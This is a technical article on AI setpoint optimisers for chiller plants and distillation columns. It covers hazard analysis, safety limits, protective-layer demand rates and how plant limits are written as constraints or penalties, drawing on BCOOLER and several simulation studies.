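# AI Setpoint Optimisation in Industrial Plants and Buildings: Constraints, Oversight and Failure Modes

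## What a setpoint optimiser does and when its errors are dangerous

A setpoint optimiser is software that chooses target values, called setpoints, for the equipment in a plant, such as how cold the water leaving a chiller should be, how much air a fan should move, or how hot the bottom of a distillation column should run. The optimiser changes only these targets. Ordinary controllers operate the valves and motors to reach them, as they did before anyone added AI.

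Owners install these systems mostly to save energy or increase output. Space cooling alone uses around 10% of the world's electricity, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), so even a modest saving is worth having. The paper describes BCOOLER, a learning optimiser that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran on chiller plants at two live sites. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

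### From the sensor to the optimiser

A water-cooled chiller plant moves heat out of a building through two loops of water. In the chilled-water loop, pumps push cold water through coils in the air-handling units. Warm room air blows across the coils and gives up heat and moisture, and the water returns warmer. The chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves heat from that water to the condenser-water loop. A second set of pumps sends the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where some of it evaporates, cooling the rest. Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps to provide enough capacity and to keep running if one fails.

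A distillation column, though a different sort of machine, has much the same layers of control. It separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid, the reflux, flows back down the column to improve the separation.

| Layer | Chiller plant | Distillation column |
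|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Water thermometers, flow meters, compressors, fans, pumps | Tray thermometers, pressure gauges, steam and reflux valves |
| Local controllers | The loop that holds the chiller's outgoing water at its setpoint | Loops for temperature, pressure and liquid level |
| Plant control system | Building management system | Distributed control system |
| Optimiser | Chooses water temperatures, flows and how many machines run | Chooses temperature or purity targets |

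If the optimiser sets a target of 44 °F (about 6.7 °C) for the water leaving a chiller, it sends that number to the building management system, which at BCOOLER's sites ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. The number then goes to the chiller's local controller. If the outgoing water measures 46 °F, for example, the controller runs the compressor harder until the water cools to 44 °F. It keeps adjusting the compressor to hold that temperature as occupancy and sunlight change. BCOOLER sent new commands every five minutes. At one of the two sites, each set contained twelve commands, including the temperature setpoints of three chillers, the condenser-water flow and the number of cooling towers in use.

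The local loops hold their setpoints very well. In the simulated plant of *OperAItor* (2026), a distillation column's pressure loop adjusts the flow of cooling water to the condenser. When that water arrived 3 °C warmer than usual, the loop opened its valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure strayed by no more than 0.011 bar. No setpoint had to change. But the same loop would drive the column to a wrong pressure just as reliably, because it does not check whether its setpoint makes sense.

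The layers also run at different speeds. Skogestad, a chemical engineer whose work on plantwide control sets out the standard hierarchy, gives timescales of seconds for the local loops, minutes for the supervisory control above them, and typically about an hour for the layer that computes new setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives a longer interval for economic decisions, every few hours or days. BCOOLER updates more often than these upper layers, sending one set of commands every five minutes, or 288 sets a day.

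AI can enter the hierarchy at other points too. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by where the software attaches. It can tune an existing loop, replace the loop, work with a predictive controller, or supply setpoints from above. A setpoint optimiser does the last of these and leaves the loops alone. Yokogawa (2023) announced that a learning algorithm had run a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for almost a year. That algorithm, by contrast, controlled the equipment directly, with no local controller in between to handle its errors.

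### Who applies the setpoint, and how the software picks it

In advisory mode, the optimiser recommends setpoints and a person decides whether to enter them. Operators at the German chemicals business Evonik Oxeno work this way on a column that separates 1-butene, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. A model generates recommended operating conditions within seconds, and the operators review them before changing anything. Daily steam use fell by 6% on average after the model's dashboard came into use in late 2024. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant could account for some of the fall. Evonik is also developing a way to send the model's results to the plant control systems automatically.

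In closed-loop mode the optimiser's setpoints take effect without a person approving each one. BCOOLER worked this way. Once an operator flipped a switch to let the building management system accept its commands, they took effect until a person or an automatic rule handed control back to the conventional sequence. Luo and colleagues call these commands "recommendations", although no person approved each one. Nine government agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Their advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security.

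Chemical plants usually use model predictive control (MPC) to carry out economic targets. Engineers build a mathematical model of the process. At each step, the controller takes the latest measurements and calculates which series of moves over a period ahead gives the lowest cost while keeping the predicted temperatures, pressures and levels within their limits. It applies only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation, so the period it plans for keeps moving forward. A move can be a valve position or a setpoint for a lower-level control loop. The method is only as good as its model, and someone has to build, check and maintain that model for each plant. Luo and colleagues give this as their main reason for using a different method.

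Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces much of that modelling with experience. The software takes actions, receives a score for each, and learns which actions score well in which conditions. BCOOLER's score was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. At each step it predicted the results of up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints, discarded those it expected to break a limit, and sent the one with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time, it instead experimented on the working plant by sending a promising combination whose result it could not predict well, in order to learn from it.

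### Why a small change in a number can do harm

A plant often runs most cheaply right beside a limit. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an active constraint as one that the plant should keep at its limiting value, in present conditions, for the best economic result. In his view, the most important part of running a process economically is usually to find these limits and stay close to them. Engineers leave a gap, called the back-off, to allow for noise and disturbances, and this gap costs money. In one of his examples, opening the feed valve of a gas well further brings more gas, but if the upstream pressure falls below 170 bar, the reservoir may suffer damage. In another, slowing the fan in a cattle barn in winter keeps the heat in but lets carbon dioxide build up, and above 3,000 parts per million the cows get sick.

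The same is true of the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water means less work for the chiller, so the most energy-efficient setpoint tends towards the warmest water the building can tolerate. Luo and colleagues describe occasions when BCOOLER raised the supply temperature as high as it could under a 45 °F limit. A thermometer that reads one degree low is a minor problem when the plant runs at 41 °F, but at 44 °F the same fault uses up the whole margin.

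The best operating point sometimes lies where several limits meet. *ARRTOC* (2023) simulated a process whose economic optimum was at the intersection of three active constraints, which made it hard to keep to all three under noise and disturbances. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a large language model write purity setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes, with an automatic safety check behind it. In one large set of runs the check intervened 590 times, and 534 of those interventions came from a product specification that lay exactly on a safety limit. Setpoints could therefore be blocked even when the column was behaving well. This is one column in simulation, but the problem of having no margin between a product specification and a safety limit does not depend on the language model.

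Effects also take time to appear, and the delay varies widely. A change to water flow shows within about five minutes. Stopping a chiller has longer consequences, because BCOOLER's constraints allowed a chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours, to protect the machine. Before stopping one, the optimiser has to predict correctly whether the remaining chillers can cool the building for the next two hours. BCOOLER's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used handwritten rules for that decision instead.

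Rosenthal also warns that a pair of setpoints can look reasonable and turn unsafe a few cycles later, so his check simulates 30 minutes ahead. In his early results, the check blocked 23 and 25 proposals out of 120 at each of the two operating conditions where he reports any intercepts, and every simulated violation came within the first five minutes. Delayed violations therefore seem to be a lesser danger than immediate ones in that column, but they are the greater danger in a building with thermal mass and a two-hour rule on chillers.

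A wrong setpoint can also affect more of a site than a local fault does. A faulty valve in one room makes that room uncomfortable, but a wrong chilled-water setpoint affects everything on the loop. One of BCOOLER's two plants served several university buildings, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In a column, the setpoints also affect each other. On Rosenthal's benchmark, a standard measure of interaction between the top and bottom purity loops is about 36, where 1 would mean that neither loop disturbed the other.

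A wrong setpoint can harm people, equipment, the product or the services that depend on the plant. It can leave people in a crowded room with stale air or overheat a hospital ward. It can damage equipment by making a chiller start and stop too often, or by taking a well or vessel outside its pressure limits. If it makes a column miss its purity target, the product is unsaleable or carries the impurity into the next unit. Harm to dependent services is the easiest to overlook, because a clinic or server room can get too hot while every machine in the chiller plant is working normally.

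### Is the optimiser safety-critical?

People who build and regulate these systems disagree about whether the label fits. The disagreement affects how much testing an owner pays for and who has to sign off the installation.

On one view, the optimiser is an efficiency tool whose errors the plant's existing protection will contain. Industrial plants already have interlocks, fixed logic that stops or blocks equipment when it passes a limit, whatever the setpoint. The more hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and actuators whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. If these work, the worst a bad setpoint can do is waste steam, spoil a batch or trip the plant. Aramco and Yokogawa took this view when they put learning agents on a gas-treatment unit at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new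 milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and states that the underlying safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. This is a sensible design running on a live plant, but intact protection doesn't necessarily cover every new way the agents could drive the unit.

The opposing view, argued mainly by CISA and its partners, is that the optimiser can create hazards of its own. They say that adding AI to a control network "inevitably generates new failure states", and that existing safety procedures need revising to include them. Interlocks cover the failures their designers thought of, but an optimiser that searches thousands of setpoint combinations may find one that nobody has run before.

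Second, a plant that runs with smaller margins will cross its limits more often. Each crossing is a demand on the protective system, meaning that the system has to act. If the protection fails on a fixed fraction of demands, five times as many demands means five times as many failures, even if the protection itself is unchanged.

The protection can also get worse. CISA lists bypasses of safety processes among the risks of AI in operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, including building management systems). It also warns that operators who rely on the software lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If the optimiser and the check on its commands both read the same thermometer, one drifting sensor defeats both. These points rest on the judgement of nine agencies and ordinary control reasoning, not on accident counts.

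Both views can be right, but for different plants. The efficiency-tool view is right where devices with their own sensors, logic and actuators stop every harm that a wrong setpoint could cause before it happens. The optimiser and its network must have no way to alter those devices, which must be designed for as many demands as the optimiser will place on them. The plant must also be safe when stopped. If any of these conditions fails, the optimiser is part of the hazard and the owner should treat it as such.

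The last condition is the one that causes problems in buildings. A chiller usually has a low-temperature cut-out that shuts it down before the water inside freezes, whatever the setpoint. The cut-out protects the chiller by stopping the cooling, and that shutdown harms the clinic on the same loop.

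## Finding the hazards of each setpoint

A hazard review starts with a list of every setpoint the optimiser can write. The reviewers should take it from the plant control system's record of which points accept outside commands, because a vendor's description may omit a point that somebody opened during commissioning. The list should include equipment counts and on/off commands as well as temperatures and flows. For the BCOOLER site with twelve commands, the list would have twelve rows.

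For each setpoint, the reviewers ask what happens if the value goes too high, goes too low, changes too fast, changes too often, sticks, or arrives late. If the chilled-water temperature is too high, for example, the clinic on the loop overheats. If it is far too low, water can freeze inside the chiller. A sudden drop loads every running chiller at once and may start another, and frequent changes can wear machines out by making them start and stop repeatedly. A value that suited a cool night can stick through a hot afternoon. A late command also leaves an outdated value in force, but for a shorter time. Reviewers easily overlook sticking and lateness because the number on the screen looks normal.

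Asking six questions about each of twelve setpoints gives 72 answers, most of which will describe minor consequences, usually some wasted electricity. For the rest, the reviewers record the harm, how long it would take to occur, and what would stop it if the optimiser kept sending the same value.

### HAZOP and STPA

Process plants usually do this work through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, calls it the most commonly used method of its kind in the world. A team divides the plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, and states what each node should do. It then applies guide words such as No, More and Less to the flow, temperature and pressure there to identify deviations, such as "More temperature" at the bottom of a distillation column. For each deviation, the team works out the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.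 A checklist in the University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* includes reverse flow, which people tend to forget. The electrical standards body IEC publishes the international guide to the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

The HAZOP guide words More and Less cover a setpoint that is too high or too low. Questions about timing need their own guide words, such as Early and Late. Harmful combinations of setpoints are harder to find, because a HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended, one node at a time. An optimiser can choose two setpoints that are each within their normal range and do harm only together. A good team may notice such a pair, but the node-by-node routine doesn't prompt it to look for one.

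System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands. The argument for it is that accidents can happen even when no component fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. A chiller optimiser could make the same sort of mistake if a flow meter's reading dipped during a valve changeover and the software, treating the dip as a fall in demand, stopped a chiller.

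The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the measurements coming back. Then they take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when the plant needs it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
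- it stops too soon or goes on too long (for commands that last).

Leveson and Thomas want analysts to write out each unsafe command with its source, type, action, context and hazard. For a chiller plant, one might read, "The optimiser gives the command to stop a chiller while the afternoon load is still rising, which overheats the clinic." The context matters most, because stopping a chiller is safe on most evenings. Finally, the analysts work out why the optimiser might send that command, for example because of a bad weather forecast or a false reading.

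STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe command even where a safeguard exists, and the list doesn't show which commands are likely. An owner can end up with a hundred unsafe commands and no basis for deciding which to address first. The control diagram also doesn't show which equipment is close together, so it normally omits hazards such as a refrigerant leak beside an electrical cabinet or a fire that spreads from one machine to the next.

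Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at much lower cost. They advocate the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details, so the claim deserves some caution. Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, make a narrower claim that is easier to accept. They say that HAZOP suits hazards that involve a failure, while STPA also finds those where the equipment is reliable but the behaviour is still unsafe. An industrial plant often already has a HAZOP on file. Its owner can reopen the nodes that the optimiser's setpoints affect, then run STPA on the optimiser's commands alone, which is a much smaller job than analysing the whole plant.

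### Limits that already exist

Reviewers can look up the limits for many setpoints. *Hot and cold water systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives temperatures for water systems. California's *Food and Agricultural Code section 34001* gives times and temperatures for milk. The CDC, the American public-health agency, tabulates airflow for hospital rooms, and ASHRAE (2017), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, covers computer rooms. For freezing, the working limit comes from the chiller's manufacturer instead.

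| Setpoint | Limit | Harm beyond it | Why an optimiser would approach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hot water | At least 60 °C in the store; 50 °C at the outlet within a minute, or 55 °C in healthcare (HSE) | Legionella bacteria grow | Cooler water loses less heat |
| Pasteurisation | 161 °F (72 °C) for 15 seconds, or 145 °F (63 °C) for 30 minutes (California) | Dangerous bacteria survive in the milk | Less heating, more milk an hour |
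| Air in an isolation room | Flows inwards, with 12 air changes an hour (CDC) | Infectious air reaches the corridor | Less fan power |
| Air entering servers | The recommended range, 18–27 °C for most equipment | Less reliable machines, then shutdowns | Warmer air needs less cooling |
| Chilled water | The maker's minimum; plain water freezes at 0 °C | Ice damages the chiller | Colder water lets pumps and fans run slower |

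Legionella causes Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, and it is a bad hazard to leave to software because no ordinary plant sensor detects it. A tank at 52 °C can seem to be running steadily and efficiently until somebody falls ill. Water that is too hot can scald, so HSE's *Managing legionella in hot and cold water systems* calls for mixing valves close to the taps where people are at risk. The minimum temperature also depends on the type of system. CIBSE, the British body for building-services engineers, describes lower-risk residential systems that make hot water at 50 °C, partly because heat pumps run more efficiently at that temperature. CIBSE consulted HSE about which systems count as lower-risk. An optimiser trained on one of these systems would learn to use a temperature that is dangerous in a hospital.

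Pasteurisation depends on two setpoints, temperature and pump speed. In a continuous pasteuriser, the hot milk runs through a holding tube, and the pump speed and tube size determine how long it stays there. The Alabama Administrative Code describes a valve that sends milk forward only if it is at 72 °C when it leaves the tube, and otherwise returns it to the start. That valve protects well against a low temperature setpoint but would not, by itself, catch a pump running so fast that hot milk spends only 12 seconds in the tube. Product changes add a hazard of the "stuck" kind, since California's 30-minute process needs 150 °F for richer or sweetened products, five degrees more than for plain milk. The milk rules in the Montana Department of Livestock's *PMO Grade A Plants* require dairies in the voluntary hazard analysis programme to manage pasteurisation as a critical control point, a step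 where losing control makes the food unsafe.

An isolation room stays at lower pressure than the corridor because fans remove more air than they supply, as the Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms (AIIRs)* (2023) explains. The usual American minimum difference is only 2.5 pascals, about the pressure exerted by a quarter of a millimetre of water. Suppose fans supply a room with 150 litres of air a second and remove 200. If an optimiser cuts the exhaust by a quarter to save fan power, the two flows become equal and the room loses its protection, even though 150 litres a second is an ordinary exhaust flow. Rooms for patients with weak immune systems work the other way round, with air flowing out to keep germs from getting in. The same cut would make one of these rooms slightly safer, so the reviewers have to assess each room according to its use.

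ASHRAE's requirements for servers apply to the air entering the equipment, so the temperature needs to be measured there. If the optimiser reads only one sensor in the supply duct, that sensor can show 25 °C while the servers at the top of a rack take in their own warm exhaust. ASHRAE also publishes an "allowable" range that is wider than its recommended one. Servers perform best and most reliably within the recommended range, so an optimiser should not routinely use the wider one.

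Warmer chilled water usually saves energy, but an optimiser may make the water colder to cool a building ahead of a hot afternoon or to let the pumps slow down, which risks freezing the water inside the chiller. Slow water stays in the chiller longer and loses more heat there, so a low temperature and a low flow together raise the risk of freezing more than either would alone. The metal inside the chiller is also colder than the water leaving it, so ice can begin to form while the outlet thermometer still reads a few degrees above zero.

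### How often the protection has to act

Where a separate device does stand between a wrong setpoint and an accident, the owner needs to know how much to rely on it. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how many accidents a year to expect from one chain of events. The analyst estimates how many times a year something starts the chain, then multiplies that number by each protective layer's probability of failing when it has to act. The company compares the result with its own target. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

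In an invented example, a reactor has a trip system that shuts off the heating at high pressure and fails on 1 demand in 100. Under conventional control, the pressure reaches the trip point 0.1 times a year, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one in 1,000 years. The owner then installs an optimiser that runs the reactor nearer its limit, and demands rise to 0.5 a year. With the same trip system, the rate of hazardous events rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years.

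If the pressure were normally distributed around its setpoint, narrowing the gap from 4 standard deviations to 3.6 would be enough to produce a fivefold rise. Real disturbances are less regular, so the owner should count trips and near-trips for some months before installation and keep counting afterwards.

The starting figure of 0.1 a year is close to the best that an owner may assume. HSE's *Control systems* gives 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about 0.09 a year, as the lowest rate of dangerous failures that anyone may claim for an ordinary control system. A presentation by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) gives the same limit from IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries. It adds that an owner who counts ordinary control as a protective layer may claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than ten. Limits programmed into the plant control system are worth having,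 but they can't account for much of the calculated risk reduction. Neither can operators, because HSE typically assumes that a person fails to take the right action on 1 demand in 10, and on 1 in 100 at best.

HSE also advises that failures of an ordinary control system, even one with no safety role, should not place more demands on the protective system than the designers of that protection anticipated. It regards a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment. The page is old enough to describe parts of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, as drafts, and a setpoint optimiser is one step removed from direct control, but the point about demands still applies to it.

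The trip system would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 500 to bring the invented reactor back to 0.001 events a year. The standards grade such systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A failure on 1 demand in 100 is at the top of SIL 1, and 1 in 500 is well inside SIL 2. The optimiser's savings would have to pay for a better trip system.

### More than one demand a year

The simple multiplication stops working when demands become frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, shows this with a trip system that fails dangerously once in 25 years and has a test every year. At 0.1 demands a year, the usual sum gives one accident in 500 years. At 100 demands a year it gives two accidents a year, which is impossible, because the system itself breaks only once in 25 years. King replaces the sum with

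*H* = *λ*(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

where *H* is the number of hazardous events a year, *λ* the yearly rate of dangerous failures in the trip system, *D* the number of demands a year, and *T* the time between tests in years. The formula is for a single-channel system with a short test interval. If the invented reactor's trip system has a test every year, failing on 1 demand in 100 corresponds to a *λ* of 0.02, and the two methods compare as follows.

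| Demands a year | Events a year, simple multiplication | Events a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00098 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.020 |

The two agree well at low rates, so the fivefold warning still holds, though the factor is strictly about four and a half. By 20 demands a year, the result has levelled off at the failure rate of the trip system, because a demand soon follows each failure, while the system is still broken.

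IEC 61511 classes a safety instrumented function as low-demand if it faces up to one demand a year, and as high-demand above that. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that engineers rate a low-demand function by its probability of failure on demand, but may rate a high-demand function by either that probability or its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The standard gives no guidance on which to choose, and the choice can change the result. In King's example, the protection on a gas vessel had to act about 22 times a year. It needed SIL 1 when rated by failures per hour, but the usual low-demand calculation gave SIL 2, which costs more to build and maintain.

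Regardless of that choice, a SIL 2 function may consist of single components with no spare in low-demand mode, but in high-demand mode it must keep working after any one hardware fault, which normally means a second sensor and a second valve. An optimiser that raises the demand rate from 0.8 to 1.2 a year can therefore leave an existing SIL 2 trip short of the standard, even though the trip is unchanged and the calculated risk has risen by less than 50%.

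More frequent testing is not a practical solution. Lundteigen and colleagues analysed a similar gas vessel and found that it needed about 1.8 tests for every demand when rated by probability of failure on demand, or 9 tests a year at 5 demands a year and 36 at 20. With a target ten times stricter, it needed 18 tests for every demand, which would wear out the equipment. They suggest giving credit for each real demand that the system handles correctly, but say the industry still needs agreed guidance on how.

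Some safety functions are in high-demand mode even before AI is installed. King gathered figures for five groups of safety functions in which between 1% and 10% were in this mode, often to the analysts' surprise. The owner should therefore find the present demand rate of each trip before assessing how much an optimiser would add to it.

### Which setpoints to hand over

The optimiser should not write a setpoint if a wrong value could injure someone or make a product unsafe, and no separate device would stop the harm in time. This rules out hot-water storage temperatures, the airflows of isolation and protective rooms, and the speed of a pasteuriser's pump. The pasteurisation temperature is a closer call because the valve guards it, but the legal minimum leaves little to gain from changing it, and every dip below that minimum sends milk round again. The optimiser also should not write any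 setpoint that would place more demands on a trip than its designers assumed, or more than one a year, until the engineers have reassessed that trip. Reviewers should also exclude any setpoint if they can't say what a wrong value would do.

A setpoint should get a narrow band if a wrong value could do real damage, but slowly, and if a sensor in the right place would show the problem and a separate device would limit it. Chilled-water temperature, server inlet temperature and the purity targets of a column usually fall into this group. The band has to be narrower than the official range. For example, if servers must stay below 27 °C, the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 °C, the local controller overshoots by 1 °C, and the hottest rack runs 2 °C above the sensor (all invented figures), the highest setpoint to allow is 23.5 °C. Every value in the band should also be safe if the setpoint sticks there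 until someone notices, which could take a whole weekend on an unstaffed site. The band should also come with limits on how fast and how often the setpoint may change.

The reviewers should leave a setpoint free, within the equipment maker's range, if the worst result of any value is a larger energy bill. The load split between two identical cooling towers is normally such a setpoint. Before settling the list, the reviewers should recheck the free and banded setpoints in pairs for any two that act on the same flow, pressure or piece of equipment. If a pair is safe only in certain combinations, the optimiser needs a limit on the combination, or it should control only one of the two.

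## Writing plant limits as constraints

An engineer knows what "keep the chilled water below 45 °F" means, but an optimiser needs an inequality in named setpoints and sensors. The inequality can restrict the command itself or the result of the command. Luo and colleagues give a simple example of each. The limit on a command is

*a*₁ ≤ 42

where *a*₁ is the temperature setpoint of one chiller in °F. This is an action constraint. The limit on a result is

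max(*θ*₁, *θ*₂, *θ*₃) ≤ 45

where *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are the next three readings of a water thermometer. This is an observation constraint. At BCOOLER's five-minute steps, three readings cover the 15 minutes that its model predicted. If the model predicts 44.2, 44.8 and 45.3 °F for some combination of setpoints, the highest reading breaks the limit and the optimiser must not send that combination.

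Software can guarantee an action constraint because it only has to compare two numbers it already has before sending a command. An observation constraint applies to future readings, which the software has to predict. The sun can come out or a lecture hall can fill, warming the water in a way the model did not predict. BCOOLER met its observation constraints only to the extent that its predictions were right.

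An action constraint guarantees only that the value sent to the plant stays within its limits. A chiller with a 42 °F setpoint but too little capacity for a hot afternoon may still deliver water at 46 °F without breaking the constraint. An owner who cares about the actual water temperature also needs an observation constraint.

### Limits on change, running time and mode

A rate limit restricts how far a setpoint may move in one step:

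|*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁| ≤ *r*

BCOOLER had a smallest and a largest allowed step for each continuous setpoint. If *r* is 0.5 °F every five minutes, moving from 42 °F to 45 °F takes half an hour, which gives people time to notice a mistake. But the same limit also slows the return to 42 °F. Where one direction is clearly safer, allowing larger steps in that direction is sensible.

A minimum running time depends on the machine's recent history. BCOOLER's two-hour rule, written in five-minute steps, allows the software to switch a chiller on or off only if the chiller has stayed in its present state for the last 24 steps. This is still an action constraint, because that history is known when the software acts. The software should read it from the chiller's own status, because an operator or a cut-out may have stopped the chiller without a command from the optimiser.

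Other limits depend on how the plant is running. When the weather is cold enough, some chiller plants can cool the water without their compressors, which is called free cooling. At one BCOOLER site, the chilled-water setpoint could range from 42 to 52 °F in free cooling and from 40 to 52 °F in ordinary operation. The configuration therefore needs a set of limits for each mode and a rule for the moment the plant switches between them.

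### How BCOOLER's list came about

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to compile 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. The managers had never needed to state their limits so formally. They could tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but found it much harder to list every such situation in advance.

Some of the limits were complicated even once someone had identified them. One had the form

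*t*₁ ≤ min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁)(*o*₁ − *l*₂)/(*h*₂ − *l*₂))))

where *t*₁ is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. It looks like a sliding limit. Suppose *o*₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the basic limit falls in a straight line from 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside to 42 °F when it is 90 °F outside. At 75 °F outside the line gives 46 °F, the formula adds 3 to make 49 °F, and if the fixed ceiling *h*₃ is 48 °F, the limit is 48 °F. (These numbers are invented.) To keep such formulas manageable, the team required each observation constraint to limit one sensor that the optimiser's actions could affect, with everything else on the other side of the inequality.

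The constraints also conflicted with one another. During some control steps BCOOLER produced no action, and the team found that the constraints had eliminated every candidate. It is easy to create such a conflict by accident, even when each rule is reasonable by itself. Suppose a single setpoint serves both modes, stands at 41 °F, and may move by at most 0.5 °F a step. The plant then switches to free cooling, where the minimum is 42 °F. The rate limit caps the next setpoint at 41.5 °F, so no value satisfies both limits.

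Limits that were too tight did not always stop the optimiser, and some were found only by comparing it with the conventional controller. Several times, the conventional controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Trane and the team relaxed those constraints. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them.

An owner can find many of these mistakes before installation by checking a year of the plant's logged data against the proposed list of limits. Every hour in which the existing controller violated a limit needs an explanation. The limit may be wrong, but the plant may also have been running badly for years, so past violations alone do not justify relaxing a limit.

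Vague comfort limits also cause trouble. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that studies of building control had no common way of expressing comfort limits. One study reported an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another kept temperatures within 1.2 °C of the setpoint, and a third kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Each can be used as a constraint only after someone specifies which sensor it applies to, at what times, and over how long.

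### A constraint or a penalty

So far each limit has been a hard constraint, meaning that the optimiser minimises energy use only among the choices that it predicts will break no limit. The alternative is to allow violations and charge for them. The optimiser then minimises

energy + *w* × violation

where the weight *w* sets the price of one unit of violation. The danger is that the optimiser will pay the price whenever the savings are larger.

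A hypothetical chiller plant uses 400 kWh an hour when its supply water is at the 45 °F limit, and each degree warmer saves 6 kWh an hour. The engineer has to choose a penalty for each degree-hour above the limit.

| Supply water for one hour | Energy (kWh) | Total with a penalty of 4 | Total with a penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °F | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 47 °F | 388 | 396 | 402 |
| 50 °F | 370 | 390 | 405 |

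With a penalty of 4, the total is lowest at 50 °F, the top of the setpoint range, and would be lower still at 52 °F. The optimiser therefore sets the water to 50 °F and reports a good saving. With a penalty of 7, it keeps the water at 45 °F. The threshold is 6, the energy saved by each degree-hour of violation. Economists and control engineers call this the shadow price of the limit.

The shadow price changes with the plant's operating conditions. On a hotter day with a heavier load, relaxing the limit by a degree might save 9 kWh instead of 6, and the penalty of 7 that worked the day before would be too small.

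The shape of the penalty also matters. Many controllers penalise the square of the violation, so small violations add almost nothing to the objective. If the penalty in the example were 6 times the square of the violation, the optimum would be 0.5 °F over the limit. Doubling the weight would halve the violation to 0.25 °F, but no finite weight would bring it to zero. A penalty proportional to the violation can. *ElastiQP* (2026), a paper on robot control, explains that once the weight of such a penalty exceeds the shadow price, it gives the same solution as a hard limit unless the constraints conflict. Engineers call this an exact penalty.

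Reinforcement learning often uses penalties because it has no model for checking constraints. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a penalty in the training score does not guarantee that any given decision will satisfy the constraint.

### Two simulation studies from November 2026

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. They ran model predictive control (MPC) and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, each with twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2, and compared them with "hard" versions. The hard version of MPC used a penalty of 1,000. The hard versions of SAC and DDPG used a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty weight during training while violations continue, in this case up to 100. They measured violations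 in Kelvin-hours, where one Kelvin-hour is 1 °C outside the comfort band for an hour.

| Method | Energy, weight 2 (kWh/m²) | Violation, weight 2 (K·h) | Energy, hard (kWh/m²) | Violation, hard (K·h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The hard version of MPC used 6.8% more energy and had 33% less violation. The hard versions of the learning controllers, SAC and DDPG, used 30–33% more energy, with 43% less violation for SAC but only 11% less for DDPG. At the lowest weights, the controllers left the heating off, and violations reached 2,390 Kelvin-hours in a 14-day test, an average of about 7 °C outside the band.

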